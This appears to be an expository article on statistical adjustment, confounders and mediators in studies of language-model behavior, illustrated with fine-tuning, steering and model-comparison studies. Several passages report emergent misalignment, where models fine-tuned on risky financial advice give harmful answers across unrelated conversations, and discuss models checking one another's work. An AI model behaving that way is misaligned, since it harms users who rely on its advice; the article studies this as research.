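# When controlling for a covariate erases a real effect in studies of model behavior

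## What controlling for a variable does, and what a causal graph adds

Controlling for a variable, or adjusting for it, means comparing cases that have equal values of it. For example, a researcher studying whether training a language model on a certain dataset makes harmful answers more common might compare only answers of equal length, questions of equal difficulty or models of equal capability. The dataset is the treatment, the variable whose effect is in question. The rate of harmful answers is the outcome, and length, difficulty and capability are covariates, the variables the analysis adjusts for. Papers on model behavior often report that an effect disappeared after such an adjustment. This can happen either because the effect was never real or because the adjustment removed a real effect. Readers tend to conclude the first, but the numbers in the paper can look exactly the same in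 both cases.

Han (2026) ran into this problem in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*. Han trained Qwen3.8-27B to write Korean in a plainer style, with few lists or headings and far fewer words. Nothing in the training concerned financial warnings. But on questions about securities, the retrained model was about 22 percentage points less likely than the original to include the warnings that Korean industry rules call for, such as the warning that an investor may lose the principal. Its median response length also fell, from at least 1,329 characters to 152 on a separate set of 637 prompts.

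Short answers leave little room for warnings, so the obvious next step is to add length to the regression, the equation that predicts whether a warning appears. Han did so, using the logarithm of length. In the usual version of this story the effect of the training then drops to zero. Here it went past zero and changed sign, as though the training had made warnings more common. Han rejected that result, because the training had itself shortened the responses. (The 22-point figure has a weakness of its own. Han could not confirm afterwards which version of the model had produced which of these responses.)

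*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) raises a milder form of the same question. In the study, 530 people from 52 countries talked to four models without knowing which was which. They preferred the two models that the researchers had trained on human preference ratings, but those two were also wordier. People may have liked the extra words or something else about the training. If the training produced the extra words, they could be a rival explanation for the preference or part of how the training worked.

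### What these studies handle

A language model is a neural network that produces text piece by piece. Its weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen dataset. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at some stage of training, so Han's original and retrained models are two checkpoints.

Activations are the numbers that a network computes internally as it processes a text, so they differ from one prompt to the next while the weights stay fixed. Researchers treat a list of activations as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction in that space is a weighted mix of the network's units, and some directions track a recognizable trait of the text, such as formality. Steering means shifting the activations along a direction while the model runs and observing what happens to the output. A related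 intervention multiplies chosen units by a constant. In *Length Representations in Large Language Models (2025)*, scaling the units most involved in length changed output length, while scaling the least involved units made no significant difference.

Much of the interest in the effects of fine-tuning comes from emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow bad data behaves harmfully across a broad range of unrelated conversations. Anyone who studies this has to ask whether the data changed the model's conduct generally or changed something else, such as the length or fluency of its responses, that affects the measurement.

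A covariate's causal role can also depend on what each row of the dataset represents, which may be a prompt, a response, a checkpoint or a family of models. Among responses from one checkpoint, the fine-tuning data are fixed, and response length varies mostly with the prompt. Among checkpoints, length may vary because of the fine-tuning data.

Han's second experiment used 8,139 ambiguous questions about Korean social groups and measured how often each checkpoint gave an answer when the correct reply was that the answer is unknown. The questions came from only 264 templates, and questions from the same template share wording, so they are not independent evidence. When Han resampled whole templates instead of single questions, two of the three style-trained checkpoints no longer differed clearly from the original model.

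Across six checkpoints, three trained on restyled text and three on the unedited text, the change in median response length and the change in answer rate correlated at −0.965. A single gap between the two groups accounted for 93 percent of the range in length, so the coefficient mostly reflects the difference between the groups. Among the three style-trained checkpoints alone, the relationship was positive.

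### Partial correlation and its relatives

Adjustment is simplest with one covariate. Suppose a researcher has collected many fine-tuned checkpoints. Let X be the formality of the text used to fine-tune each one, Y the share of its responses that contain a warning, and Z its average response length. The researcher fits the straight line that best predicts X from Z, then subtracts the prediction from each checkpoint's X. The differences, called residuals, are the part of X that length does not linearly predict. Repeating the procedure for Y gives a second list of residuals. The partial correlation of X and Y given Z is the ordinary correlation between the two lists.

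With a single covariate there is no need to compute the residuals, because the three pairwise correlations are enough:

r_XY.Z = (r_XY − r_XZ r_YZ) / √((1 − r_XZ²)(1 − r_YZ²))

The product r_XZ r_YZ is the correlation X and Y would have if they were linearly related only through Z. The numerator subtracts this product from their actual correlation. The denominator rescales the result, because the residuals vary less than the original variables.

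Controlling for a covariate can therefore change the sign of a correlation even when the correlations involved are ordinary. If length correlates at 0.8 with formality and at 0.75 with warnings, the product is 0.6. Controlling for length then turns a raw correlation of 0.6 between formality and warnings into a partial correlation of zero, and a raw correlation of 0.5 into one of about −0.25.

Linear regression does nearly the same thing. When all three variables have mean 0 and variance 1, the coefficient of X in a regression of Y on X and Z is (r_XY − r_XZ r_YZ) / (1 − r_XZ²). The numerator is the same as in the partial correlation, so the two are zero together and otherwise have the same sign. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions (2024)* proves the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, which extends this to any number of covariates. The coefficient of X is the slope of Y on the residual of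 X after regressing X on the covariates, and using the residual of Y instead of Y gives the same coefficient. People usually describe this coefficient as the effect of X "holding Z constant", but the textbook warns against taking the phrase too seriously. The theorem is an algebraic result and doesn't imply that anyone held Z constant, as an experimenter sometimes can.

*Why "controlling for a variable" doesn't (usually) work* (Dynomight, 2022) gives an example with data on five people's weight and drinking. When the regression includes only drinking, each daily drink is associated with 4.5 kg less body weight. Adding calories to the regression, with the same five people, changes the estimate to 0.3 kg more per daily drink.

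There are other ways to adjust:

- Stratifying sorts the cases into bands of Z, compares X and Y within each band and then combines the results.
- Matching pairs each treated case with an untreated one that has the same, or nearly the same, value of Z.
- Filtering keeps one band and discards the rest, as when an evaluator drops every response above a certain length.

Filtering often passes for data cleaning, but it conditions on a variable just as a regression does.

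The methods differ in what they assume about the shape of the relationships. Rohrer (2018), in *Thinking Clearly About Correlations and Causation*, points out that a linear regression can leave some of a covariate's influence in place if that influence is nonlinear. Stratifying doesn't assume linearity, but it becomes unworkable when the covariate takes many values or when there are several covariates. Measurement error weakens all of these methods. Choosing a better method doesn't settle whether to control for the covariate at all, and *Statistical Control Requires Causal Justification* argues that controlling for a badly chosen covariate can leave an estimate more biased than making no adjustment.

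### Causal graphs

A causal graph records assumptions about what affects what. Each variable is a point, and an arrow from A to B means that changing A would change B. The arrows cannot form a loop. An arrow does not show the size or shape of the effect. The researcher draws the arrows from knowledge of the subject, not from the data, and anyone who disagrees can point to the arrow they reject.

Any path through a graph, however long, breaks down into three shapes.

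In a chain, X → M → Y, the treatment X changes the mediator M, which changes the outcome Y. X and Y correlate because X affects Y, but adjusting for M removes the correlation if no other path connects them.

In a fork, X ← C → Y, the confounder C is a common cause of X and Y. X and Y correlate although neither affects the other, and adjusting for C removes the correlation.

In a collider, X → Z ← Y, X and Y both cause Z. X and Y can be uncorrelated, but adjusting for Z makes them correlate. Suppose an evaluation set includes only prompts that are long or difficult. The short prompts in the set must then be difficult, so length and difficulty are negatively correlated within the set even if they are unrelated among prompts in general. If X and Y are uncorrelated and each correlates at 0.6 with Z, the formula above gives a partial correlation of −0.56 between X and Y.

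Causal graphs also let researchers separate observing a value from setting it. A response may be short because the question was easy, so its length is a clue about the question. If a researcher has told the model to be brief, length is no longer much of a clue. Kirk and colleagues describe an example in which researchers set length, from the dataset they built on, for which people rated responses from 21 models. The researchers had instructed those models to stay under 50 words, partly so that length would not confound the ratings.

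Each variable in a causal graph has an equation that computes it from its direct causes plus some unexplained variation. Observing a variable leaves all the equations unchanged, but setting it replaces the right-hand side of its equation with a constant (Shimokawa, 2025, *A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation of Partial Regression*). The variable then stops responding to its causes, and everything downstream of it responds to the new value.

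The total effect of X on Y is the change in Y when someone sets X to a different value and lets everything downstream respond. If all the equations are linear, this effect is the product of the coefficients along each path of arrows from X to Y, summed over all such paths. In a fork, there is no such path, so X has no effect on Y, however strongly the two correlate.

### The same correlations from a chain and a fork

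In the collection of checkpoints, X is the formality of the fine-tuning text and Y is the rate of warnings. We again assume that every variable has variance 1. Two causal structures could have produced the data.

In the chain, training on formal text makes a model write longer responses, and longer responses contain more warnings. If X is formality, M is response length and Y is the number of warnings, the equations are M = 0.8X + e₁ and Y = 0.75M + e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are unrelated leftover variation. The correlation is 0.8 between X and M, 0.75 between M and Y, and 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 between X and Y.

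In the fork, length is the common cause C, and the fine-tuning text has no influence on it. Some models were wordy before fine-tuning, and developers tended to choose formal text for them. Wordy models also give more warnings regardless of the fine-tuning text. With X = 0.8C + e₁ and Y = 0.75C + e₂, C correlates with X at 0.8 and with Y at 0.75, and X and Y again correlate at 0.6.

The partial correlation has the numerator 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.75 in both stories, which is zero.

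| | Chain: X → M → Y | Fork: X ← C → Y |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of X and Y | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Correlation of X and length | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Correlation of Y and length | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Partial correlation of X and Y given length | 0 | 0 |
| Change in Y when someone raises X by 1 (total effect) | 0.6 | 0 |
| Change in length when someone raises X by 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Change in X when someone raises length by 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
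| Change in Y when someone raises length by 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

An analyst with the checkpoints and a computer can fill in only the first four rows. A developer who wants more warnings needs the fifth. Fine-tuning on formal text will increase warnings if the chain is correct, but if the fork is correct, the money spent on it will be wasted.

More data would not distinguish the two stories. If the leftover variation is normally distributed, both imply the same joint distribution of the three variables. Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, calls such graphs observationally equivalent, meaning that each can produce any distribution the other can. Dynomight makes the same comparison with alcohol, food and weight. If drinking makes people eat more and eating makes them heavier, a randomized trial would find that alcohol adds weight. If eating leads people both to drink and to gain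 weight, the trial would find no effect. In both cases, a survey that adjusts for food would show no association between alcohol and weight.

If a coefficient falls to zero when a covariate is added to the model, that is weak evidence that the covariate is a confounder. *Confounding and collinearity in regression analysis* extends this warning to coefficients that grow or change sign, because mediators also correlate with both the treatment and the outcome.

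### What can tell them apart

Time order is the easiest evidence to get. An effect cannot come before its cause, so if the researcher measured each model's wordiness before any fine-tuning, the fine-tuning did not produce it, which rules out the chain. If length is measured on the fine-tuned model's responses, it came after the treatment and cannot have influenced the choice of training text. It could still be a proxy for how wordy the model was beforehand, so a measurement from before fine-tuning is useful.

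Adjusting for a covariate can bias the estimate even when the covariate comes before the treatment. In Pearl's example, the covariate is a common effect of two hidden causes, one of which also affects the treatment and the other the outcome.

Assigning the treatment is much stronger. If a researcher decides by coin toss which models receive formal text, this removes every arrow into X, so a model's wordiness no longer affects whether it receives formal text. The correlation between X and Y then falls from 0.6 to zero in the fork but remains in the chain. The researcher can estimate the total effect by comparing outcomes, without adjusting for length. Language models are well suited to this because a laboratory can copy one starting checkpoint and train the copies differently. Han did this in the experiment on ambiguous questions, keeping the prompts, training recipe and amount of data fixed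 and varying only the text that the model learned to reproduce. The checkpoints trained on restyled text answered 2.34 percentage points more often, on average, than those trained on the unedited text.

A researcher can also intervene on the covariate, but setting length and measuring only the warnings cannot distinguish a chain from a fork. Raising length raises warnings by 0.75 in both cases (last row of the table). To tell them apart, the researcher also needs to know whether the treatment changes length.

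In the financial-warnings study, response length could not have been a common cause of the training and the warnings, because Han chose the training before the models responded. The retrained model's responses were far shorter than the original's. Han then set the length too, by instructing both models to write about 100, 200, 400 or 800 characters. The retrained model was still 3 to 5 points less likely to give a warning at 400 and 800 characters, but at 100 and 200 the difference was indistinguishable from zero. Han concludes that length is sufficient to reproduce most of the 22-point drop, but does not claim that the training caused the drop through length. That claim would require further definitions and assumptions to separate the part of the effect that passes through length, the mediator, from the part that does not. Whichever route the effect took, a user who asks the retrained model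 about securities receives fewer warnings.

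## Confounders and the cases where adjustment is right

In the fork, a model's wordiness before fine-tuning is a confounder because it affects both the treatment and the outcome, so it is right to compare models that were equally wordy before fine-tuning.

Statisticians and epidemiologists long defined a confounder by its correlations. *On the definition of a confounder* (VanderWeele and Shpitser, 2013) describes the traditional confounder as a variable that precedes the treatment, is associated with it, and is also associated with the outcome among cases that had the same treatment. An analyst can check these conditions without knowing what causes what, but adjusting for a covariate that meets them can still bias the estimate.

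Suppose developers with large budgets buy formal text and start from large models. Suppose also that recent models tend to be large and tend to give more warnings, while size affects neither the text nor the warnings. Size then correlates with both, so it meets the older definition of a confounder. But the text and the warnings have no common cause, so the raw comparison between formal and informal text is already correct. Adjusting for size would bias it. Among models of equal size, those from developers with small budgets tend to be recent, so informal text would appear to increase warnings. VanderWeele and Shpitser use a graph of this shape as their counterexample to the older definition.

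Another shortcut is to adjust for a covariate and see whether the estimate changes. Some applied researchers follow a "10 percent rule" and drop any covariate that changes it by less than 10 percent. VanderWeele and Shpitser construct a case in which this rule discards a real confounder. In their example, the outcome would occur in 30 percent of cases if everyone had the treatment and in 20 percent if nobody did. Because of the confounder, the observed rates are 40 percent among the treated and 30 percent among the untreated. Both rates are 10 points too high, so the errors cancel in the difference, and adjusting leaves it unchanged.

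They call a set of covariates sufficient if adjusting for it removes all confounding, and minimal if no smaller part of it is sufficient. They define a confounder as any pre-treatment covariate that belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set. This is slightly broader than "common cause". Suppose developers choose the fine-tuning text based on a model's score on a short wordiness test. The score has no influence on later warnings, so it is not a common cause. It still counts as a confounder, because wordiness affects the choice of text only through the score, and so adjusting for the score removes the confounding as well as adjusting for wordiness does.

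### The back-door criterion

Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, gives a test for choosing covariates that uses the graph and not the data. A back-door path is any path between the treatment X and the outcome Y that begins with an arrow pointing into X. Such a path can make X and Y correlate even if X has no effect. The test goes as follows:

1. Draw the graph, including causes that nobody has measured.
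2. Choose a candidate set of covariates. If X can affect any of them, directly or through other variables, the set fails.
3. List every back-door path between X and Y, following arrows in either direction.
4. Check that the set blocks each path. A covariate in the set blocks a path that runs through it as the middle of a chain or a fork. A collider blocks a path without any adjustment, as long as the set contains neither the collider nor anything downstream of it.

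If the set passes, the data are enough to work out what would happen if someone set X to a value x:

P(y | set X = x) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

The formula takes the rate of the outcome at each value of the covariates among cases with X = x, then averages those rates, weighting each by how common that covariate value is in the whole population. Suppose half of all models are wordy, and developers train 80 percent of the wordy models and 20 percent of the terse ones on formal text. Wordy models give warnings in 60 percent of responses and terse ones in 20 percent, regardless of which text they were trained on. The raw rate is then 52 percent for models trained on formal text and 28 percent for the rest, a gap of 24 points. The formula gives 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 20 = 40 percent for both groups. The raw rates were misleading because wordy models made up 80 percent of the formal-text group and 20 percent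 of the other.

Adjusting for a confounder alone can leave a back-door path open. In one of Pearl's examples, a variable is a common cause of treatment and outcome, but it is also a collider on a longer back-door path. Leaving it out keeps the short path open, but adjusting for it alone opens the long one. An analyst has to also adjust for another variable on the long path, and either of two will do. If nobody has measured the variables needed to block a path, adjustment cannot recover the effect.

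### Random assignment and released models

Assigning the treatment by coin toss removes every arrow into X and therefore every back-door path, including those through common causes nobody has thought of. The test then passes without any covariates. The groups can still differ by chance. With six checkpoints, the three that receive formal text may happen to be wordier than the others. A confidence interval accounts for this kind of error, and adding checkpoints reduces it, but more data does not reduce bias from confounding.

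Companies don't assign training methods to their models at random. Two models from different companies differ in size, data, release date and safety training, and a single decision, such as how much to spend, can influence all four. To estimate the effect of safety training on refusal rates by comparing released models, a researcher would have to adjust for size, data and release date, but companies keep much of the relevant information secret.

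Confounders also arise within a single network. A network processes text in a series of layers, each with its own activations. The layers differ in many ways, and so do the datasets researchers use to probe them.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, dealt with both kinds of difference. They studied why steering works for some traits and fails for others, using six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families and 38 multiple-choice datasets, of which 26 covered personality and opinions, seven covered safety and five covered truthfulness. Every question had a desired and an undesired answer. On half the questions in each dataset, they recorded the activations for both answers and subtracted one average from the other to get a steering vector, the direction in which to push the activations. On the other half, they added this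 vector at different strengths and measured steerability, which they defined as how much the model's preference for the desired answer rose with each unit of strength.

Their best predictor of steerability was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the steering vector divided by the variance of the activations within the two groups of answers. They treated each combination of dataset and layer as one observation and found that the ratio's correlation with steerability ranged from 0.69 to 0.82 across the six models.

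A layer may separate the two answers clearly and also respond strongly to steering without one causing the other, and so may a dataset with unusually clear questions. Layer and dataset are therefore plausible common causes. They cannot be mediators, because the signal-to-noise ratio did not influence which layer or dataset the researchers picked, so adjusting for them is right. Across all models, the correlation was 0.76 before adjustment and 0.74 after adjusting for either dataset or layer.

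The same adjustment for layer nearly eliminated the correlation for another predictor, intrinsic dimension, which estimates how many dimensions the differences between paired activations occupy. Its correlation with steerability was between 0.16 and 0.39 in the individual models, but only 0.07 overall after the adjustment. The researchers conclude that intrinsic dimension probably reflected differences between layers. In this case, the drop does suggest that the original correlation was spurious, because the graph makes it very likely that layer is a common cause of both variables.

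The surviving correlation of 0.74 is weaker evidence than it looks, because Bhattarai and Alhanai adjusted for layer and dataset separately. Each adjustment leaves the effect of the other variable in place. If some layers score high on both measures and some datasets do too, each partial correlation can stay high even when adjusting for both at once would eliminate the correlation.

The length of the steering vector is another possible common cause. It appears in the numerator of the signal-to-noise ratio, and it also affects steerability, since a longer vector pushes the activations further at the same nominal strength. On the personality datasets, squared length alone correlated with steerability at 0.60 to 0.72 in the Qwen and Gemma models, but at only −0.03 and 0.12 in the two Llama models. Length is probably not the whole explanation, because the average alignment between the steering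 vector and the individual pairs of activations, which ignores length, predicted steerability almost as well as the signal-to-noise ratio did.

Bhattarai and Alhanai also ran a simulation in which they knew the true direction of the trait. The signal-to-noise ratio correlated at 0.91 with how closely the steering vector matched that direction, which may be why the ratio predicts steerability. But within each configuration of the simulation, only the random seed and the gap between the two groups of answers varied, and a wider gap improves both the ratio and the match. This is another fork, with the gap as the common cause. The correlation is still good enough for predicting whether steering will work, but it doesn't show that raising the ratio would make a model easier to steer, and Bhattarai and Alhanai say that their analysis is not causal.

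### Capability as a covariate

Capability is harder to place in a causal graph than layer or dataset, because its role changes with the question. Across released models, scores on a law exam and a medical exam correlate, largely because a capable model does well on both. If a researcher wants to know whether the two exams have anything else in common, adjusting for capability is right, because it is a common cause of both scores. Its role can be different in a study of whether extra training on computer code changes how often a model admits mistakes. If the training raises capability, and higher capability changes how often the model admits mistakes, then capability is a step between the treatment and the outcome, and adjusting for it would discard part of the effect. Capability measured before the extra training can still be a confounder, for example if developers gave the training to their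 best models.

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) adjusted for capability, which could play either role in their study. If one model checks another's work, it helps if the two make different mistakes, so they asked whether models that write differently also fail differently. They collected about 50 responses from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts. They measured the distance between the models in each of the 703 possible pairs by how much better two responses compressed together than apart, since texts with patterns in common compress well together. They then removed the part of this distance that they could predict from scrambled versions of the same responses, so the remainder depended on the order of the characters and not just their frequencies.

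The outcome was the rate at which both models in a pair gave the same wrong answer on ten benchmarks, corrected for chance. The covariates were the pair's average accuracy, the gap between the two models' accuracies, and semantic distance, a measure of how much their open-ended responses differed in meaning.

| Covariates | Compression distance and shared errors | Semantic distance and shared errors |
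|---|---|---|
| Capability only | −0.148 | −0.019 |
| Capability and the other distance | −0.216 | +0.160 |

The figures are partial rank correlations, averaged over the benchmarks. Pairs whose writing differed more shared fewer errors. With both kinds of covariate included, the 95 percent interval ran from −0.309 to −0.122, and the estimate was negative on all ten benchmarks.

Semantic distance is an odd thing to adjust for, because similarity in meaning between two models' jokes and stories does not cause the models to miss the same chemistry question. Semantic distance and compression distance both measure the same responses, and both presumably reflect differences in how developers built the models. Adjusting for semantic distance may partly control for that common cause, but it also changes the question to whether pairs that differ equally in meaning share fewer errors when their writing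 differs more in other respects. The two distances correlate at 0.789, and only about 37 percent of the variance in semantic ranks is left after adjusting for compression distance. Tieman and Markou therefore warn against reading the +0.160 as evidence that differences in meaning are harmful. For the same reason, the move from −0.148 to −0.216 is not in itself evidence of a stronger effect.

Whether to adjust for capability depends on what the reader wants to learn. Someone choosing among existing models may already know their accuracy and want to know whether compression distance adds anything, and adjusting for accuracy answers that. A reader who hopes to reduce shared errors by building models in more varied ways needs the total effect, because building models differently would probably change their accuracy too, and the adjusted figure leaves out any effect that comes through that change.

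Tieman and Markou calculated capability from the same benchmark answers as the outcome. A model that happened to guess badly on some questions has both a lower accuracy score and more errors to share with other models, so the same luck affects both the covariate and the outcome. Measuring capability on separate questions would fix this, but it would not settle what causal role capability plays.

The estimate also depends heavily on the form of the adjustment. It was −0.026 when capability entered as a straight line in the raw scores, −0.110 with a curve and −0.143 with ranks. Tieman and Markou prefer ranks because ranks can capture any relationship that consistently rises or falls, whether or not it is a straight line. That choice is reasonable, but the size of the association varied more than fivefold between methods that all count as "controlling for capability".

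### Treatments that come in a bundle

Random assignment removes confounding, but it doesn't show which feature of the treatment caused an effect. A fine-tuning dataset has a topic, a tone, a vocabulary and a typical length, and a model receives all of these together.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) came across this problem in *An Emergent Mirage*, while studying how persistent emergent misalignment is. They took an existing dataset of financial questions with risky answers and had GPT-4o write a safe answer to each question, which gave them 6,000 pairs. They then trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in three phases, either on risky, safe, then risky answers or on safe, risky, then safe answers. In each case they froze the original weights and trained a small set of added weights, with very few in one version and many more in another.

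At every 25th training checkpoint, the researchers asked the model eight harmless questions unrelated to the training and sampled 50 responses to each. A second model scored each response from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. A response counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 on alignment and above 50 on coherence, so that gibberish would not count.

Misaligned responses rose sharply after the researchers first trained the model on risky answers. When they switched to safe answers, the rate fell within about 40 examples. It stayed low when they returned to the risky answers, so the short course of safe training seemed to have made the model immune to their effect.

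Then Rao and colleagues noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. They made a version of the safe data in which each answer had about as many tokens (the word pieces that a model reads and writes) as its risky counterpart, while trying to preserve the meaning. After training on these shorter safe answers, the model became misaligned again when training returned to the risky data. They saw similar trends with medical advice.

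The long answers were part of the treatment and lay on no back-door path, so they were not a confounder. Even if the safe data had been assigned to models at random, the models that received it would still have received long answers. The original experiment correctly showed what training on that dataset does, but it would have been a mistake to attribute the immunity to the safety of the advice.

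Rewriting the training answers to equal length is also different from adjusting for the length of the model's responses. Training may change response length, as it did in Han's study of financial warnings, and comparing only responses of equal length would then hold a consequence of the treatment fixed. Rao and colleagues instead changed the treatment before training began and left the model free to respond at any length. Their comparison therefore still concerns a total effect, but of a different dataset.

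The new comparison does not show that length alone produced the immunity. Long safe answers protected the model and short ones didn't, but Rao and colleagues did not test long risky answers or long answers on a neutral subject, so length may protect only when the content is safe. The models trained on long safe answers also saw more safe text per question.

Rao and colleagues conclude that the evidence for emergent misalignment is less robust than earlier papers claimed. They also looked for an internal sign that earlier work had reported, an abrupt turn in the direction in which the added weights change during training. They saw only one such turn, in the first phase, and it did not coincide with the rise in misaligned responses.

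Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, replies that matching the lengths removed the apparent immunity but not the misalignment. The difference in length was in the safe answers that Rao and colleagues produced for their own experiment, not in the datasets of the papers they criticize. With the lengths matched, misalignment still appeared after training on risky answers and still receded after training on safe ones, but the recovery no longer lasted. Nadaf argues that, if anything, this makes misalignment look more persistent, since a model that seems to have recovered can relapse.

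Nadaf has a stake in the answer, because the rest of the paper presents experiments meant to show that emergent misalignment has a real basis inside the network. But the order of the phases supports the reply. In the runs that began with risky answers, the model became misaligned before any safe answers appeared, so the length of the safe answers cannot explain the misalignment. Rao and colleagues themselves write that their findings do not imply that emergent misalignment is absent.

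Nadaf also points out that the paper has no tables, error bars or significance tests, which makes it hard to say how large the change was. But Nadaf accepts that a conclusion about training can reverse when a superficial property of the data changes. That seems right, and it applies to any study that compares two datasets and names only one of the differences between them.

### Covariates measured with error

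Even when a covariate is a true confounder, researchers can often measure it only imperfectly. A benchmark score approximates capability, and a few test prompts give a rough idea of how wordy a model is. VanderWeele and Shpitser call a covariate a "surrogate confounder" if it can reduce confounding but never eliminate it, typically because it stands in for the real confounder.

The formula for partial correlation shows how much can remain. In the fork, wordiness correlates at 0.8 with formality and 0.75 with warnings, and adjusting for it brings the correlation between formality and warnings from 0.6 to zero. Suppose the researcher's measure of wordiness correlates at only 0.8 with true wordiness, and the error is random. The measure then correlates at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 with formality and at 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 with warnings. The partial correlation is

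(0.6 − 0.64 × 0.6) / √((1 − 0.64²)(1 − 0.6²)) ≈ 0.35

A correlation of 0.35 therefore survives although formality has no effect on warnings at all. Better measurement helps, but slowly:

| Correlation of the measure with true wordiness | Partial correlation left between formality and warnings |
|---|---|
| 0 (no better than not adjusting) | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.22 |
| 0.95 | 0.13 |
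| 1 | 0 |

A correlation that "survives controlling for capability" may do so only because the benchmark is a poor measure of capability. Adding checkpoints doesn't fix this, because it only makes the researcher more certain that the leftover correlation isn't zero.

An exception is when the measurement itself determined the treatment. If developers assigned the text based only on the score on the short wordiness test, adjusting for that score removes all the confounding, however badly it measures wordiness.

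When a single confounder is measured with random error, adjusting for it gives an estimate between the raw correlation and the correct one, so the direction in which the estimate moves is informative about the correct value. In the study of shared errors, adjusting for the capability gap alone gave an association of −0.037, and adding average accuracy gave −0.148. The association grew stronger as the control became more complete, which suggests that a noisy measure of capability would hide part of the association rather than create it. This evidence is only suggestive because the measurement errors in that study come from the same answers as the outcome and so are not random.

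*Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues, 2026) considers a network that predicts alcohol misuse from brain scans. If misuse is more common among men in the data, the network will give a higher probability of misuse to any brain that looks male. A common remedy is to subtract the part of each prediction that sex can explain. Pfeuffer and colleagues prove that this generally leaves some of the bias in place. A scan is an imperfect indicator of sex, so even among men, those with more typically male brains still get higher predictions. They recommend including sex as a separate term in the model, alongside the scan, when estimating what the scan contributes.

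The same measurement error leads to a different mistake in the chain, where formality affects warnings only through wordiness. Adjusting for the imperfect measure again leaves 0.35, and a researcher who took that remainder at face value would wrongly report that formal text also affects warnings directly.

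## Mediators and how adjusting for them removes a real effect

When formal training text affects warnings only through response length, the mediator, adjusting for length removes the entire effect. A treatment can also work in several ways at once. Training a model to write plainly might make warnings rarer both by shortening its responses and by making a warning less likely at any given length. Adjusting for length then removes the part of the effect that passes through length and leaves the rest.

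Suppose a laboratory makes two copies of a model, trains one of them to write plainly and asks both about the same list of topics. Let X be 1 for the retrained copy and 0 for the original. For each topic, M is the copy's average response length in hundreds of characters, and Y is the percentage of its responses that include a warning. If the relationships are linear, two equations describe them:

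M = m₀ + aX + e₁

Y = y₀ + cX + bM + e₂

The training changes length by a. Each extra hundred characters changes the warning rate by b. At a fixed length, the training changes the warning rate by c. The constants m₀ and y₀ are starting levels, and e₁ and e₂ are leftover variation. Substituting the equation for M into the equation for Y gives

Y = (y₀ + bm₀) + (c + ab)X + (be₁ + e₂)

The total effect of the training is therefore c + ab. A regression of Y on X alone recovers it, because the laboratory chose which copy to train and X is unrelated to the leftover variation. A regression of Y on both X and M gives X a coefficient of c, as long as e₁ and e₂ are unrelated to each other. Fujita and Hattori (2026) prove the same result in *When AI Generates Covariates* for equations that also contain pre-treatment covariates.

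Let a = −2, b = 10 and c = −1. The training shortens responses by 200 characters, each hundred characters is worth 10 points of warnings, and the training costs one more point at any length. The total effect is −1 + (−2 × 10) = −21 points, and the adjusted coefficient is −1. If the original copy averages 500 characters and gives warnings in 60 percent of responses, the equations imply these rates:

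| | Original | Retrained | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in characters | 500 | 300 | −200 |
| Warnings at each copy's own average length | 60% | 39% | −21 points |
| Warnings if both wrote 500 characters | 60% | 59% | −1 point |
| Warnings if both wrote 300 characters | 40% | 39% | −1 point |

In a study of ordinary size, a one-point difference would probably not be statistically significant, and the paper might report that the effect disappeared after controlling for length. But people who use the retrained copy would see warnings 39 percent of the time instead of 60.

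An analyst can't tell from the regression output whether a covariate is a confounder or a mediator. Adding a covariate to a linear regression always changes the coefficient of X by the product of two slopes, the slope of the covariate on X and the slope of the outcome on the covariate with X held fixed. Here the product is −20. If the covariate is a confounder, this product is bias and the analyst is right to remove it, but if the covariate is a mediator, it is the indirect part of the effect.

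### Overadjustment bias and proxies

Epidemiologists call this error overadjustment bias. They once used "overadjustment" loosely for almost any excess of control variables, until *Overadjustment Bias and Unnecessary Adjustment in Epidemiologic Studies* (Schisterman, Cole and Platt, 2009) gave the bias a causal definition. It arises when a researcher estimating the total effect of a treatment controls for a variable on a causal path from the treatment to the outcome, or for a consequence of such a variable. Unnecessary adjustment, by contrast, leaves the estimate correct on average and affects only its precision. More data improves precision but does not remove overadjustment bias.

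Schisterman and colleagues give an example based on records of about 10 million births in the United States. Babies whose mothers reported smoking before pregnancy were 2.49 times as likely as other babies to die within 28 days. When the researchers compared babies of similar birth weight, the ratio fell to 2.03. Because this is an 18 percent drop, a researcher following the "10 percent rule" would treat birth weight as a confounder and adjust for it. But a baby's weight cannot have caused its mother to smoke before she was pregnant. More plausibly, smoking impairs the development of the fetus, which then affects both birth weight and survival. If so, adjusting for birth weight removed part of smoking's real effect from the estimate.

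In that account, birth weight is a proxy for the unmeasured mediator, fetal development. Adjusting for such a proxy removes part of the indirect effect. Suppose the whole effect of a treatment passes through a hidden mediator U, and the analyst adjusts for a measure equal to k times U plus random error. If the part of U not explained by the treatment and the random error both have variance 1, Schisterman and colleagues show that the adjusted coefficient is the total effect divided by 1 + k². Half of the effect remains when k is 1, and a tenth when k is 3.

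Response length may often be a proxy too. A model that tends to elaborate will both write more and warn more, even though the extra characters do not themselves produce the warnings. If fine-tuning reduces the tendency to elaborate, adjusting for length partly controls for what the fine-tuning changed.

Adjusting for a separate cause of the mediator is harmless. The amount of detail a prompt requests affects response length, but fine-tuning doesn't affect the prompt. An analyst can therefore compare two models on prompts that request equal detail and keep the full effect of fine-tuning, whereas comparing only responses of equal length would remove some of it.

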